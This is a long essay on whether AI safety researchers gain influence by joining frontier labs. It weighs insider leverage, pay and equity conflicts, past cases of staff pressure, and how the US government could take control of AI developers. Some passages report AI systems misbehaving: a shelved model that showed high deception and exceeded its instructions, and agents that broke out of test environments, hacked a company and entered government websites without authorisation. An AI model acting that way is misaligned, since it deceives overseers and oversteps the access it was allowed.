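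People at several companies can each believe theirs is the careful one. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that most employees who praise their company's safety work are honest, but work there partly because they believe in its decisions. It suggests looking for costly evidence, such as large expenditures, instead of relying on what staff say. Political donations may be a modest example. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found OpenAI workers siding with their direct competitor. So employees don't always think their own company has the best policies, though donating is much easier than changing employers.

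Zarkesh described how the belief can reinforce itself. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing it forward as desirable. If the careful company must stay ahead, any safety measure that might make it fall behind starts to look irresponsible. Rivals' good behaviour also becomes harder to recognise. 杨 reports that when OpenAI published data on its pretraining loss, Zarkesh thought people at Anthropic were more inclined to see this as a competitive tactic than as a sincere attempt to cooperate. He realised only after leaving how much this reasoning had shaped his own judgement.

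Carlsmith replies that he feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic. He admits that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which might be a lot of useful safety work. He also doesn't think the answer settles where he should work. An employee usually strengthens whatever their employer is doing, but a particular job can be good even if the employer does harm overall.

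In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) addresses people who justify racing on the grounds that they can do it more safely. He is unsure whether building a technology that threatens everyone can be moral in these circumstances, but he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

A government takeover would remove most of the reason to help the right company win. Employees who spent years extending Anthropic's lead would have extended it for whichever officials took control. They might still reasonably want the government to take over a careful company, because it could keep the company's methods and some of its staff. Even without a takeover, the lead may not help much. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expected Anthropic to have less than a month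 of lead to use for alignment when it reached the most capable AI it could control.

### Being present for the decisive choices

Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or public alignment research. He wishes he were more confident that it would. An employee who shares this worry might hope to be at the company then to argue for stopping.

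80,000 Hours says that influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job, although it can be a bonus. Employees can object to what the company does by complaining internally, blowing the whistle or resigning, but 80,000 Hours expects that in many cases this won't make a difference, and it could backfire. It advises employees to be very good at their jobs first, because managers listen more to criticism from high performers.

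Even a decision to stop might depend on governments. In an interview that one of Carlsmith's readers quoted, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, said that if he ran an AI company and its AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he personally would stop. If he couldn't tell whether it wanted to, he would ask what stopping might achieve. It might create the political will for serious regulation, or people might laugh at the "safety doomers" and carry on racing. So in the case where an insider's advice would matter most, the insider would have to predict how people outside the company would react.

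A researcher's influence from inside a company depends on the company staying in control. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a 30 per cent chance of leading when the decisive choice arrives and, if it leads, a 90 per cent chance of still controlling that choice. If it does control the choice, the researcher has a 1 per cent chance of changing it for the better. The researcher's overall chance of improving the choice from inside the company is then 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0027, or about 1 in 370.

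| Chance that the company, if it leads, still controls the decision | One employee with a 1% chance of changing it | A group with a 10% chance of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.6% |

When the middle figure falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the researcher's chance drops by more than three-quarters, to about 1 in 1,700. Becoming more persuasive is unlikely to make up for that. A 1 in 1,700 chance of improving a decision about humanity's survival could still be worth a career, though other careers might offer better odds.

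The calculation understates employees' influence in one respect, because it counts none after a government takes over. In Amadori's softer takeover, researchers keep working, and officials would presumably need their advice. If an employee kept a fifth of their influence after a takeover, the result would fall only from about 0.28 to 0.11 per cent.

The middle figure also varies by decision. Anthropic plainly controlled the decision to delay its next training run by six weeks. Amadori's argument implies that the company's control will shrink as the technology becomes more valuable, so it is least likely to make the most important choices alone. This weakens the case for joining to influence the final decision more than the case for joining to influence the next year or two.

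### Pay, loyalty and judgement

The 1 per cent figure also depends on the employee still wanting to change the decision when the time comes. 80,000 Hours warns about "golden handcuffs", where pay is high, staying longer often brings more of it, and some people leave later than they think they should. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it.

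A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic when his job might include judging whether further training was safe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. Employees with shares would lose money if Anthropic chose safety over commercial success, and could lose a great deal if it dropped out of the race. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own freedom and his family, but left open giving them up later.

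One of his new colleagues said they had never consciously thought about the value of their shares when arguing for things that would cost Anthropic money. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The colleague accepted this, but thought that friends, status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge were much stronger pressures. If so, refusing shares would remove only a small part of the bias, and an employee would also need friends who disagree with the company.

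Giving the money away doesn't entirely solve the problem either. According to an employee in the same discussion, Anthropic matches equity donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity, and from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter. So an early employee who gives away $1 million in shares sends $4 million to charity. Even a very generous employee has a reason to want the share price to rise, and may excuse that motive more easily because the money is for a good cause.

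Some readers saw an advantage in holding shares, because an employee who argues for caution can point out that it will cost them money too. Outside the company, shares may be a disadvantage. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

### Doing safety research with frontier models

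Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool or break AI systems, moved for a more practical reason. He explained in *Career Update* (2025) that after seven years at Google he found it too hard to get security papers approved. He considered starting a nonprofit, which several funders were interested in supporting, and briefly considered a university post. He chose Anthropic for a year because he could influence the design of frontier models before deployment.

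Carlini also valued being able to change his mind. He could leave Anthropic after two months if it turned out to be terrible, whereas he would owe a nonprofit's donors two or three years. He spent more than twenty hours questioning people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers, and still concluded that one should "never trust a company completely."

Much of this work would still be useful after a government takeover. Once Carlini publishes a way to attack a model, anyone can use it to test a defence, including officials running a nationalised project. Research that a company keeps secret is more vulnerable, because it will help only whoever ends up with the files. Carlsmith's work is even more vulnerable, since a government could rewrite Claude's constitution.

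Carlsmith raised a different objection to his own job. Writing "do not take over the world" into a constitution is easy, and the hard part may be building an AI that obeys any constitution at all. He gave this argument some weight but thought the work was worth trying.

Safety research can also speed up the race, because customers prefer models that do what they ask. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to help train it. The method made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, though researchers disagree sharply about which projects do.

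It is less clear how much of this research needs a frontier developer. When Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, he believed that most of the safety work he would have wanted to do fitted better inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called this belief "a bad take". Companies have an advantage in work that needs full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the newest models. But he thought their researchers easily come to see this work as the important part, partly through groupthink, and so try a fairly narrow range of strategies.

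### Setting standards that rivals copy

In the summer of 2023, Anthropic created a responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments about what safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. Within about a year, OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind had its Frontier Safety Framework. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's example seems to have influenced both. CA23 considers Anthropic's overall strategy deeply flawed but thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

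This is the Race to the Top that Amodei describes. It can work even if the company doesn't win, but the company probably has to succeed commercially, because rivals would have little reason to copy a failing business. Employees in sales and product teams can therefore claim to be helping too.

A standard can outlast the company's independence if a government adopts it, as California has done with published risk plans. But companies can loosen their own commitments, and rivals may copy them. Zarkesh objected that Anthropic had changed its promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, which he took as a sign of competitive pressure. He still counted the outside evaluators and the delayed training run as real investments in safety.

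### Informing governments

Carlsmith says a frontier developer is unusually well placed to help the public and officials by studying frightening behaviour in its newest models, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation. 80,000 Hours had the impression that AI companies were instrumental in achieving the American executive order on safe AI. A commercially successful company may also get more of policymakers' attention, which CA23 counts in favour of Anthropic's strategy.

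Some people have joined to do similar work. When Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, it announced that the economist Anton Korinek would take leave from the University of Virginia to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. It also said that Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, would connect the economic research to model training.

This reason still applies after a government takeover, more than any other does, because it assumes that governments will make important decisions. An official who has just taken charge of an AI project needs to know what its models can do, but that information has to get out of the company. One of Carlsmith's readers observed that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his view that no private company should be able to risk everyone's life, yet this view didn't appear to guide the company's lobbying.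 80,000 Hours is also concerned about the conflict of interest when a company's staff help write the rules for their employer and its competitors.

A regulator could use a good measurement of how much AI is speeding up its own development to decide when to step in. The company, which would see the same measurement first, could use it to decide which kinds of research or computing power to buy more of.

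### Working in government or for an independent body

80,000 Hours recommends several alternatives, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Irving's institute in Britain, research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and think tanks. Government pay is lower, and outsiders have less access to the newest models. But these jobs mostly don't speed up the race, and the number of good ones has grown.

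The earlier calculation can include an American official. Suppose that either the leading company or its home government makes the decisive choice, that there is an 80 per cent chance the company is American, and that the official has the same 1 per cent chance of improving the government's choice as the employee has of improving the company's. If companies keep control 90 per cent of the time, the official's overall chance is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.08 per cent, less than a third of the employee's 0.27 per cent. If companies keep control only 20 per cent of the time, the official's chance is 0.64 per cent, more than ten times the employee's 0.06 per cent.

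The two jobs are equally good when the company's chance of keeping control is about 73 per cent. The official has the advantage of not having to guess which American company will win. If the official is only a tenth as likely as the employee to change a decision, perhaps because a government has far more people, that 73 per cent drops to about 21. So someone who agrees with Amadori should lean strongly towards government, unless they think they would be nearly powerless there.

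For a British official, the 80 per cent would be much lower. Irving's account suggests that such an official can still have influence through other countries and the companies. In his first few days, he was asked to help get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He also often saw technical research shape important policy choices. He is leaving for family reasons to start a nonprofit, and he thinks now is an especially good time for many technical people to work in government.

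Joe Benton was leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent body, where he hoped to help show that independent checks are possible. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped: if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He doubted that the public would support limits on AI while nobody outside the companies could see work at the frontier. He thought a company might even lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

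An independent evaluator can inform whoever is in charge, but it still needs access. A government that took over a frontier developer might classify its work and exclude outside evaluators, so METR's influence could also shrink after a takeover. It would help if evaluators had already shown officials the need for independent checks.

Too few people may be taking these jobs. Douglas (2026) argued in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that people in AI safety put too much effort into befriending companies and too little into pressing them from outside. Many fellowships highly value mentors from frontier developers, and junior researchers hesitate to criticise a possible future employer. Carlsmith recognised the related danger of concentrating too many safety researchers at Anthropic, but he accepted adding to it because he thought his particular work would go better there.

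A researcher could try to learn at a company now and move into government when power shifts there. 80,000 Hours thinks the experience is among the best available, but warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of applicants who have worked for a frontier developer, especially if they still own shares in it. A researcher planning this move may have to sell their shares well before they know whether the government will take over.

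## What insiders have been able to change

The 1 per cent chance that an employee changes a company's decisive choice was only an illustration. Past cases can't provide a measured figure, but they show what technical staff have managed to change, what gave them leverage, and how often a government made the final decision. The physicists who built the atomic bomb are the obvious first case because some of them came to fear the weapon while they were still building it.

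### The scientists of the Manhattan Project

Scientists had far more influence over whether the United States built an atomic bomb than over what it did with one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped draft, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which started with $6,000 and moved slowly. In 1941 a British report concluded that a bomb was practical, and Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took the case to Roosevelt. The president approved a serious effort that October, and the army took it over in 1942.

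The scientists got the state to act, but they needed hard calculations and somebody with access to the president. From then on, the government controlled the project. In late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, after learning that Germany would not have one. He agreed to let his colleagues think he was leaving for family reasons, and the work continued without him.

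In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust in the United States and set off an arms race. They proposed first showing the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but couldn't meet Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four senior physicists who advised that committee, including Robert Oppenheimer, then reported that they couldn't propose any demonstration likely to end the war.

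Szilard tried again in July, when he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held it until 1 August. Truman was in Europe and apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

The petitioners had little to bargain with. They had nearly finished their work, so a threat to stop would have changed nothing, and they could not legally go to the newspapers. They also did not speak for all the scientists. In a poll of 150 at the Chicago laboratory that month, only 13 per cent wanted to keep the bomb out of the war altogether. The most popular option, with 46 per cent, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, which was vague enough to cover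 very different plans.

The scientists did better after the war, when they could speak in public and the government was divided. The War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run a new atomic energy commission and imposed long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. Alice Kimball Smith recounts in her history *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) that many of the project's scientists organised against the bill and lobbied Congress, although Oppenheimer and some other famous physicists at first supported it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, and Truman came to support civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act, which he signed in August 1946, put five civilians in charge of the commission.

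This was a partial victory. The act gave the military a formal liaison committee and kept strict secrecy rules, and the civilians continued to make bombs. In 1949 Oppenheimer and other scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead a few months later.

The scientists therefore influenced which officials controlled the weapon, but not whether officials would. That fits Amadori's argument fairly well, although the American government had funded the bomb almost from the beginning and didn't have to take it from a company. The 1946 act also somewhat supports the idea that insiders keep some of their influence after a government takes over, at least while the government is still deciding what to do.

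### Google and Project Maven

Unlike Szilard, Google's employees could embarrass their employer in public and quickly find another job. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. When the news spread in early 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and about a dozen resigned. The signatories wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare.

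They got most of what they wanted. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. But the contract was tiny by Google's standards, so giving it up cost the company little money.

The Pentagon continued Maven and hired other contractors, including Palantir. Google gradually returned to military work. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and in 2024 it fired about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. It dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, and that July it took a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million.

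Google's staff changed which company did the work and, for nearly seven years, what Google was willing to promise, but they did not decide whether the military would have the technology. A refusal might matter more with frontier AI, because far fewer companies could take over the work. But a government that can't easily replace a supplier also has a stronger reason to force it to do the work.

### The OpenAI board crisis

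In the most dramatic use of staff power at an AI company, OpenAI employees reversed a decision by the board that formally controlled the company. On 17 November 2023, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. On paper, that made them the insiders best placed to stop a chief executive they didn't trust.

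Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman came back and the board resigned. Microsoft had offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days, without any government taking part in the dispute. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had changed his mind and signed the letter.

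The employees won because almost all of them were ready to leave together and had somewhere to go. Losing the researchers would have left the board with very little. Many employees also had money at stake, since they would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

The board explained the firing so poorly that an employee who cared a great deal about safety could reasonably have thought it was a mistake, so it would be unfair to say the employees chose money or speed over safety. Still, the one time nearly all the staff of a frontier developer rose up, they did so to bring the chief executive back. That should caution researchers who hope their colleagues will rise up against a reckless one.

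Former employees later had more success by going to officials. In April 2025, several of them joined academics and nonprofit groups in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general had legal power over the restructuring that the former employees lacked.

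### Staff letters in 2026

During Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, employees of competing companies took Anthropic's side. In late February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. Within days, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. After criticism from inside and outside the company, OpenAI added clearer wording against domestic surveillance to the agreement. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees also supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

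The letter did not protect Anthropic, which the department still designated a supply-chain risk, and at OpenAI it probably affected only the terms of a contract. Anthropic's own researchers may have had more influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that they complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash. If so, staff can limit what a company can offer a government, even when they can't stop the government from punishing the company for refusing.

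A larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. In it, 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the same problem as in Gan's model.

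In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) explained that the staff wanted Washington to make sure that slowing down would be possible later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now at Thinking Machines, went further, writing in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

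Amodei signed the letter, along with several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it. OpenAI added that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, while Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a report from CNN. Because management resisted so little, the letter is weak evidence of whether staff can overrule their employers. It is better evidence of what employees and executives agreed they could not do by themselves.

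The government has granted little of the request so far, and the September accord at the White House set no limit on speed. The letter may have had more effect on what executives were willing to say. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing", according to a later letter by her and two colleagues. By September, Amodei had used the verb in the title of his essay.

Staff seem to have had a clearer effect on OpenAI's politics. Curi reported that Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits.

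OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology, though they welcomed the internal debate. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives now think some regulation is inevitable and want to shape it. Both explanations leave room for staff influence, but they make it hard to say how much would have changed without it. One source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

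### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His first post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it nine days later in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

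Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. His warning therefore rested more on what people inside believed and where he thought the race was leading than on any secret.

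The resigning researcher's warning carried more force because people who stayed at Anthropic supported it. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time key staff publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

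Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his September essay. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman and Demis Hassabis agreed the same day. Altman also matched Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that Coxon brought all this about. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and the company leaders had been discussing a slowdown since July. Work on a 3,800-word essay with a three-part plan may have begun before he resigned. Mok also noted that the executives had competitive, financial and political reasons for their statements.

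Coxon's effect on public attention is easier to see. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that attention to AI risk surged in the days after his post and that the executives' statements then added to it. This attention could eventually matter a great deal to governments. But Coxon gave up whatever influence he had over Anthropic's next training run, and a second researcher who resigned in the same way would probably get far less attention.

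Coxon and Rotblat both left because they no longer accepted the reasons for a race. Rotblat worked on a wartime military project and left quietly, while Coxon worked for a private company, so he could speak publicly about leaving. If a government took over frontier AI development and classified it, a researcher in Coxon's position might also have to leave quietly.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

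Later that month, safety staff at OpenAI directly affected a product. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

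The Associated Press reported that OpenAI delayed its latest model because of concerns its researchers had raised. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) added that the company had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier. OpenAI had just disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation.

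Unlike Franck and Szilard, safety staff here had test results that the company had agreed to take seriously and a manager whose job was to apply the standard, so they did not need to petition or threaten to resign.

OpenAI made the decision itself, but only a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump about safety, when a release that went wrong would have been exceptionally embarrassing. An agent that lies and ignores its limits is also a poor product. So the case shows that a company will listen to its safety staff when doing so roughly fits its other interests. We can't tell from it what would happen if a model behaved well with customers and was dangerous only when its developers used it.

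The sacrifice was also moderate. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, the same month it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. A delay of a month or two is a serious disadvantage when the lead changes hands so often, but it is much less drastic than dropping out of the race.

### The three dismissals that followed

Three days after OpenAI confirmed the delay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of press reports, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns.

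Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended themselves in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They wrote that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work at the time. They said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that OpenAI had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes. They denied leaking anything to the press.

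Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, and a company with dangerous technology does need to protect secrets. But Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. Nobody can negotiate even a small common rule like this without talking to people at other companies. Balesni believed that senior people at OpenAI supported his work and that he had removed the sensitive details. If employees can lose their jobs over a disagreement about what they may share, insiders seeking rules for the whole industry take a greater risk than those who only improve their own company's model.

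Korbak and colleagues feared that the firings had made others afraid to speak. Their letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and in November it began to do so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the assessors and includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Those rules partly address Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope for a job at the company. Altman had promised this access before the firings, so the letter did not create the programme, but it may have made the promise harder to drop quietly.

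### When insiders get their way

Staff have had the most influence when they were hard to replace and could leave together. OpenAI's employees had this leverage in 2023, and top researchers across the industry still have it. Curi reported that competition for talent had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. Amodei uses the same leverage when he has recruits tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise whatever practice will make them look like a good fit, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want.

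This kind of leverage may disappear when it matters most. The signatories of the July letter wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A chief executive whose AI systems can do the research has much less to fear from 700 resignations. A few people would presumably still hold the passwords, run security and approve training runs. Each of them might become more powerful than any single researcher is now, but a handful of people are easier to select for loyalty than several hundred.

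Timing matters too. The physicists had the most effect in 1941 and 1946, before officials had decided, and almost none in the summer of 1945, when the bomb was nearly ready and plans to use it were well advanced. OpenAI's safety staff reported their concerns before the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, when stopping it was still fairly easy. A researcher who saves all their influence for the end-game may therefore use it when it has the least effect.

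Most of the successes were also concessions that the company could make by itself without giving up much, involving a small contract, a political donation or a delayed release. None of these cases shows employees persuading a frontier developer to give up its place in the race. When the outcome depended on a government, insiders needed an ally with public authority, such as Bush, McMahon or the two attorneys general. Without one, they could move Maven to another contractor or get OpenAI to change the wording of a contract, but the government still got what it wanted.

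It is therefore partly true that staff can sway what their company does, which is the first premise behind joining for influence. The 1 per cent chance used in the earlier calculation may even be too low for a senior safety researcher trying to sway an ordinary release decision, but it could be much too high for a decision to stop racing altogether. The cases also give no reason to raise the estimated chance that the company will still be making the decision.

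The cases are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that became public. Suppose that staff at a company raise 100 serious concerns in a year, five reach the newspapers, and managers act on two of those five. Staff would succeed 62 per cent of the time if managers also acted on 60 of the 95 unreported concerns, but only 7 per cent of the time if they acted on five of them. The same five stories would appear either way, so public cases alone cannot show how often staff succeed.

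It isn't clear whether the public record overstates or understates insiders' influence. A company has good reason to publicise its decision to hold back a release, as OpenAI did, and employees who lose an argument often have to choose between silence and their jobs. But an engineer who privately persuades a manager to fix a dangerous flaw also leaves no public trace, and this may be how most inside influence works. State secrecy hides even more. Szilard wanted to publish his petition soon after Hiroshima, but the army kept it classified for years.

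## How a government can take control of an AI developer

The US Army could keep Szilard's petition secret because it ran the Manhattan Project, where he worked. The US government doesn't run Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it needs a contract, a statute or the company's consent before it can control one of them. It has many options, and most leave the company in private hands.

In 2024, the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted soft nationalisation rather than the Manhattan Project for AI that other people expected. In soft nationalisation, officials add controls one at a time as their worries about national security grow, and take full ownership only as a last resort. Full ownership would disrupt an industry that officials want to keep ahead of China's, and Google and Microsoft have tied their AI work closely to the rest of their businesses. It would also probably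 be unnecessary, because milder measures could give the government most of what it wants.

Cheng and Katzke listed 13 groups of these measures. Officials might take seats on a developer's board, restrict its researchers' travel, decide who gets computing power, or station inspectors permanently inside the company, as they do at nuclear power plants. In one of their scenarios, the United States learns in 2029 that China has built swarms of autonomous weapons. The US government then makes the developers put substantial resources into military AI, puts its own people on their boards, requires security clearances for key staff and limits what they can publish. The shareholders still own the developers, but this isn't far from Amadori's softer takeover, in which the chief executive has lost effective control.

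One reader objected that contracts and ordinary oversight don't count as nationalisation, since most American industries are heavily regulated and nobody calls them nationalised. The point was conceded in the reply. The term fits better once officials can overrule managers on what the company builds or who may use it.

### Contracts, clearances and secrecy

The government's mildest power is as a customer. It can decide what to buy and on what terms, and a company that dislikes the terms can refuse the sale. Even this power has limits, since the Supreme Court held in 1996 that officials generally can't end a contractor's work as punishment for speaking on public matters.

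A developer that wants classified work also needs a security clearance for its facilities, and Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting. Clearances let officials decide who may work on a project. If a company has foreign owners, officials can insist that approved Americans cast the owners' votes. Courts rarely interfere, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that judges should generally not second-guess a decision to deny a clearance. But a company can escape these controls by giving up classified work.

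Secrecy is harder to impose on a company's own research. The president's classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't simply declare a private training method secret. The Patent Office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but a developer can avoid this by not applying for a patent.

Nuclear weapons are the big exception, since American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but enforcing it might be difficult. In 1979 the government got a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information.

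### Export controls and blocked releases

A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing the technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, so a strict rule could stop a developer's foreign researchers from working on its newest model. It could also cut off customers abroad.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic block access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called this legally dubious, because officials had used a power over exports to stop Americans from using an American model in the United States. Officials probably used export controls because they had no general power to block releases. They lifted the controls before any court had settled whether they were lawful.

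A developer might challenge such a block as a restriction on speech. EFF, a digital-rights group, compares today's efforts to restrict AI models with the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. In 1999 an appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

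It is less clear whether a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, count as speech in the same way. People write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read weights. Selling access to a model that stays on the company's own computers also looks more like providing a service than publishing a program.

A licensing law would be much stronger than repurposed export powers. Congress could require tests before a release, as Amodei has proposed, or forbid companies to begin training without permission. Companies could still sue, but the Supreme Court largely deferred to Congress in January 2025, when it unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The justices relied heavily on the risk that a foreign adversary could collect Americans' data, so an American developer would have a better argument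 than TikTok did.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also direct how scarce materials, services and facilities are used. Wilfully disobeying can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a big developer, but prison is a serious threat to its chief executive.

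The act also lets officials demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold California later chose. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

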